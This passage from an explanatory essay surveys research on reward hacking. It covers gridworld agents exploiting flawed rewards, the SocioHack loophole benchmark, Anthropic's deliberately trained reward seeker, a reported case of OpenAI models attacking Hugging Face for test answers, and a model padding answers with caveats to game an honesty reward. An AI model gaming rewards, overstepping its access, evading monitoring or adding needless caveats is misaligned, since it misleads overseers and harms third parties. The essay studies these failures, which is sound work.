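Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the reward. The training method compares several attempts from the same start and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Before training, the models did badly on both the reward and the hidden score. Afterwards, the two largest earned a reward of about 22 in Boat Race by looping, with a hidden score near zero. They never tried a full lap, so training had no lap to reinforce.

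In Absent Supervisor, a short route crosses a forbidden tile, and the agent loses reward for crossing it only when a supervisor is present. The largest model earned a reward of about 40 but had a hidden score of about 25. Çağatan and Zhao also tried crediting single steps, longer memories, an entropy bonus and instructions to explore. None stopped the models from settling on the shortcut.

The models also got stuck on a game whose reward included everything the designers wanted. In Island Navigation, the agent loses a point for each step, and entering the water ends the game. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, which lost fewer points than wandering around without finding the goal. They appear to have treated the water as the goal, since both end the game. One run of the largest model learned to reach the real goal, but the other runs did not reach it reliably.

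*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* gives broader evidence from eight settings, five of them unrelated to programming. Every model tested exploited flaws in most of the settings. It also reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate of exploitation. Measures taken when the models were in use lowered the rate but did not eliminate it.

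### Loopholes in real regulations

Gridworlds contain little social knowledge, so they are a narrow test of whether such knowledge prevents hacking. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou et al., 2026) introduces SocioHack, a test made of 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 are real regulations without the amendments that later closed their loopholes. Another 20 are invented systems with planted loopholes, and the last 20 are the same invented systems rewritten as the laws of fictional worlds.

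A language model reads the rules and the scoring method and proposes a strategy, without being told to look for loopholes. A second model translates the strategy into actions from a fixed list and calculates the score. When a strategy exploits a loophole, the software adds a rule against it before the next attempt. Strategies that break a rule receive no reward, and those that beat the best score so far receive extra reward.

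The table shows the percentage of known loopholes that each method found.

| Method | Real regulations | Invented rules | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many answers from the untrained model | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Repeated prompting with the new rules | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Evolutionary search over answers | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

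On the real regulations, training improved the model's result by only 7.5 points. The model had probably read about many of the loopholes, since they came from news reports, forums and policy documents. In the fictional worlds, training did worse than simple sampling, so it is unclear how much training adds beyond recalling and combining known tricks.

One strategy for buying airline tickets shows how social knowledge can help a system get around rules. The traveller books a cheaper flight that connects in the city they want to visit, and leaves the airport there. They take only hand luggage, because checked bags go on to the final destination, and do not link a frequent-flyer account to the booking. The strategy matched nine of the ten amendments that airlines or regulators had made. Many travellers would call this clever shopping, so whether it is a hack depends on whether one takes the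 airline's side or the passenger's.

Models often refused when Liu and colleagues asked directly for loopholes, but they almost never refused when asked for the highest score, even though their answers contained loopholes. When asked to review its own loopholes, the trained model recognised 37% as exploitative, so it had proposed those strategies despite being able to identify the problem. The other 63% may reflect missing knowledge, particularly of procedural ambiguities and of how institutions interact, which the model often overlooked.

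Raising the penalties in the scoring by up to 20 times made the model take longer to find its first loophole but hardly changed how many it eventually found. New rules often banned the wording of a strategy without closing the gap, and the model later exploited the same gap with strategies in more compliant language.

SocioHack simplifies how institutions work, and a language model decides which strategies match which loopholes. The model agreed with human judges in 93 of 100 cases. The tests covered only open models and written plans, so the results do not show that an agent could carry out such plans.

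### When knowledge earns nothing

The most direct test of a knowledgeable model trained on bad rewards is Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026). The company deliberately trained a model the size of Claude Opus in 80 of its own training environments that it knew were hackable. In simulations, the model attacked computer systems without permission, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task.

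Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) reports that the model behaved no worse than the regular Opus on tasks without hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. But Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. The model had evidently kept its knowledge of right and wrong, since it acted on that knowledge whenever no score was at stake. However, Anthropic picked the training environments for their flaws, so the experiment doesn't show how a model from ordinary training would behave.

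*Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* (Doan and Anderson) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face in search of test answers. Brad Knox, who also led the review of driving rewards, considers the test's grading a probable cause. He and two co-authors point out that admitting failure earned the same failing grade as being caught cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026), a Romanian summary of a Fortune report.

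Such a grade favours cheating. Suppose a correct answer or an undetected cheat earns 1 point, and an admission of failure or a detected cheat earns 0. If the grader catches nine cheats in ten, an agent that cannot solve the task earns 0.1 on average by cheating and 0 by admitting failure. Honesty would score higher on average if a detected cheat lost more than about 0.11 points, since 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.11 is about zero. If the grader caught only half of the cheats, the deduction would have to exceed 1. These averages are the same whether or not the agent understands why cheating is wrong.

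Designers could instead reward honesty directly, but that reward is also a proxy. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026), a Spanish report on Anthropic's disclosures, describes one attempt. Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview with a reward meant to encourage honesty, and the model learned to pile up warnings and caveats because they raised its score. Anthropic went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the training environment before continuing.

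For trained language models, then, the evidence favours the explanation that they have the knowledge but are not rewarded for using it. A small traffic-signal controller that receives only queue lengths lacks the knowledge, and Pang and colleagues improved the results by supplying it. But if the reward stayed the same, an ambulance sensor would only help that controller reduce average waiting time. To protect ambulances, the designers would also have to change the reward, impose a rule, or leave the decision to somebody outside the training.

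### Knowledge held by people and institutions

People who can change the reward can supply outside judgement, and Reward Reports, the running records that Lambert and colleagues proposed, are meant to help them. A report for the junction would include the city's reason for choosing mean speed, which is that detectors already supply the figures. It would list what the designers left out, such as pedestrians and the longest wait, and what they assumed, such as that drivers would not change their routes. It could also specify when to revise the reward, for instance if any car waits more than three minutes. An engineer who later noticed drivers taking detours would know which assumption had failed.

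Writing this down doesn't change training, so a controller with a flawed reward still learns policy D even if the reward is well documented. Lambert et al. and Gilbert et al. argue for such records mainly with hypothetical cases, such as the thermostat and the video app. No published case seems to show a Reward Report changing a controller already in use.

Less formal outside judgement has changed real systems. The tokamak team retrained its policy without certain coils because physicists who knew the reactor objected to the strain. In a larger case, reported by Xataka, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them, so it froze changes for about a month in April 2026. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and required staff to fix and certify those before using them again. Human reviewers had also made mistakes, dismissing some genuine warnings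 as false alarms.

Institutions also repair their own rules, but slowly. SocioHack includes the Hatch–Waxman Act of 1984, the US law on generic drugs. Makers of brand-name drugs used it to obtain several 30-month delays against the same competitor, until 2003, when Congress limited them to one. In 2013 the Supreme Court allowed antitrust challenges to settlements in which brand-name makers paid competitors to stay off the market. Bills against some related practices had still not passed in 2026. A signal controller that makes a decision every five seconds could exploit a gap millions of times in the years it takes to amend a law.

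The people a controller affects may notice a problem long before its designers do. For example, drivers on a side street know at once that their light isn't changing. Written instructions like those Zhao and colleagues used could make it easier for these people to take part, because a resident can argue with a sentence that gives buses priority more easily than with a weight of 0.7. In that study, however, the researchers wrote all the instructions and involved no residents.

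Participation also doesn't settle whose interests should come first. If every driver at the junction voted for the policy that made their own journey faster, policy D would beat policy C by nine to one, and the vote would have the same fault as the mean-speed reward. The drivers on the side street would need a guarantee that a majority could not vote away, such as a maximum wait of two minutes.
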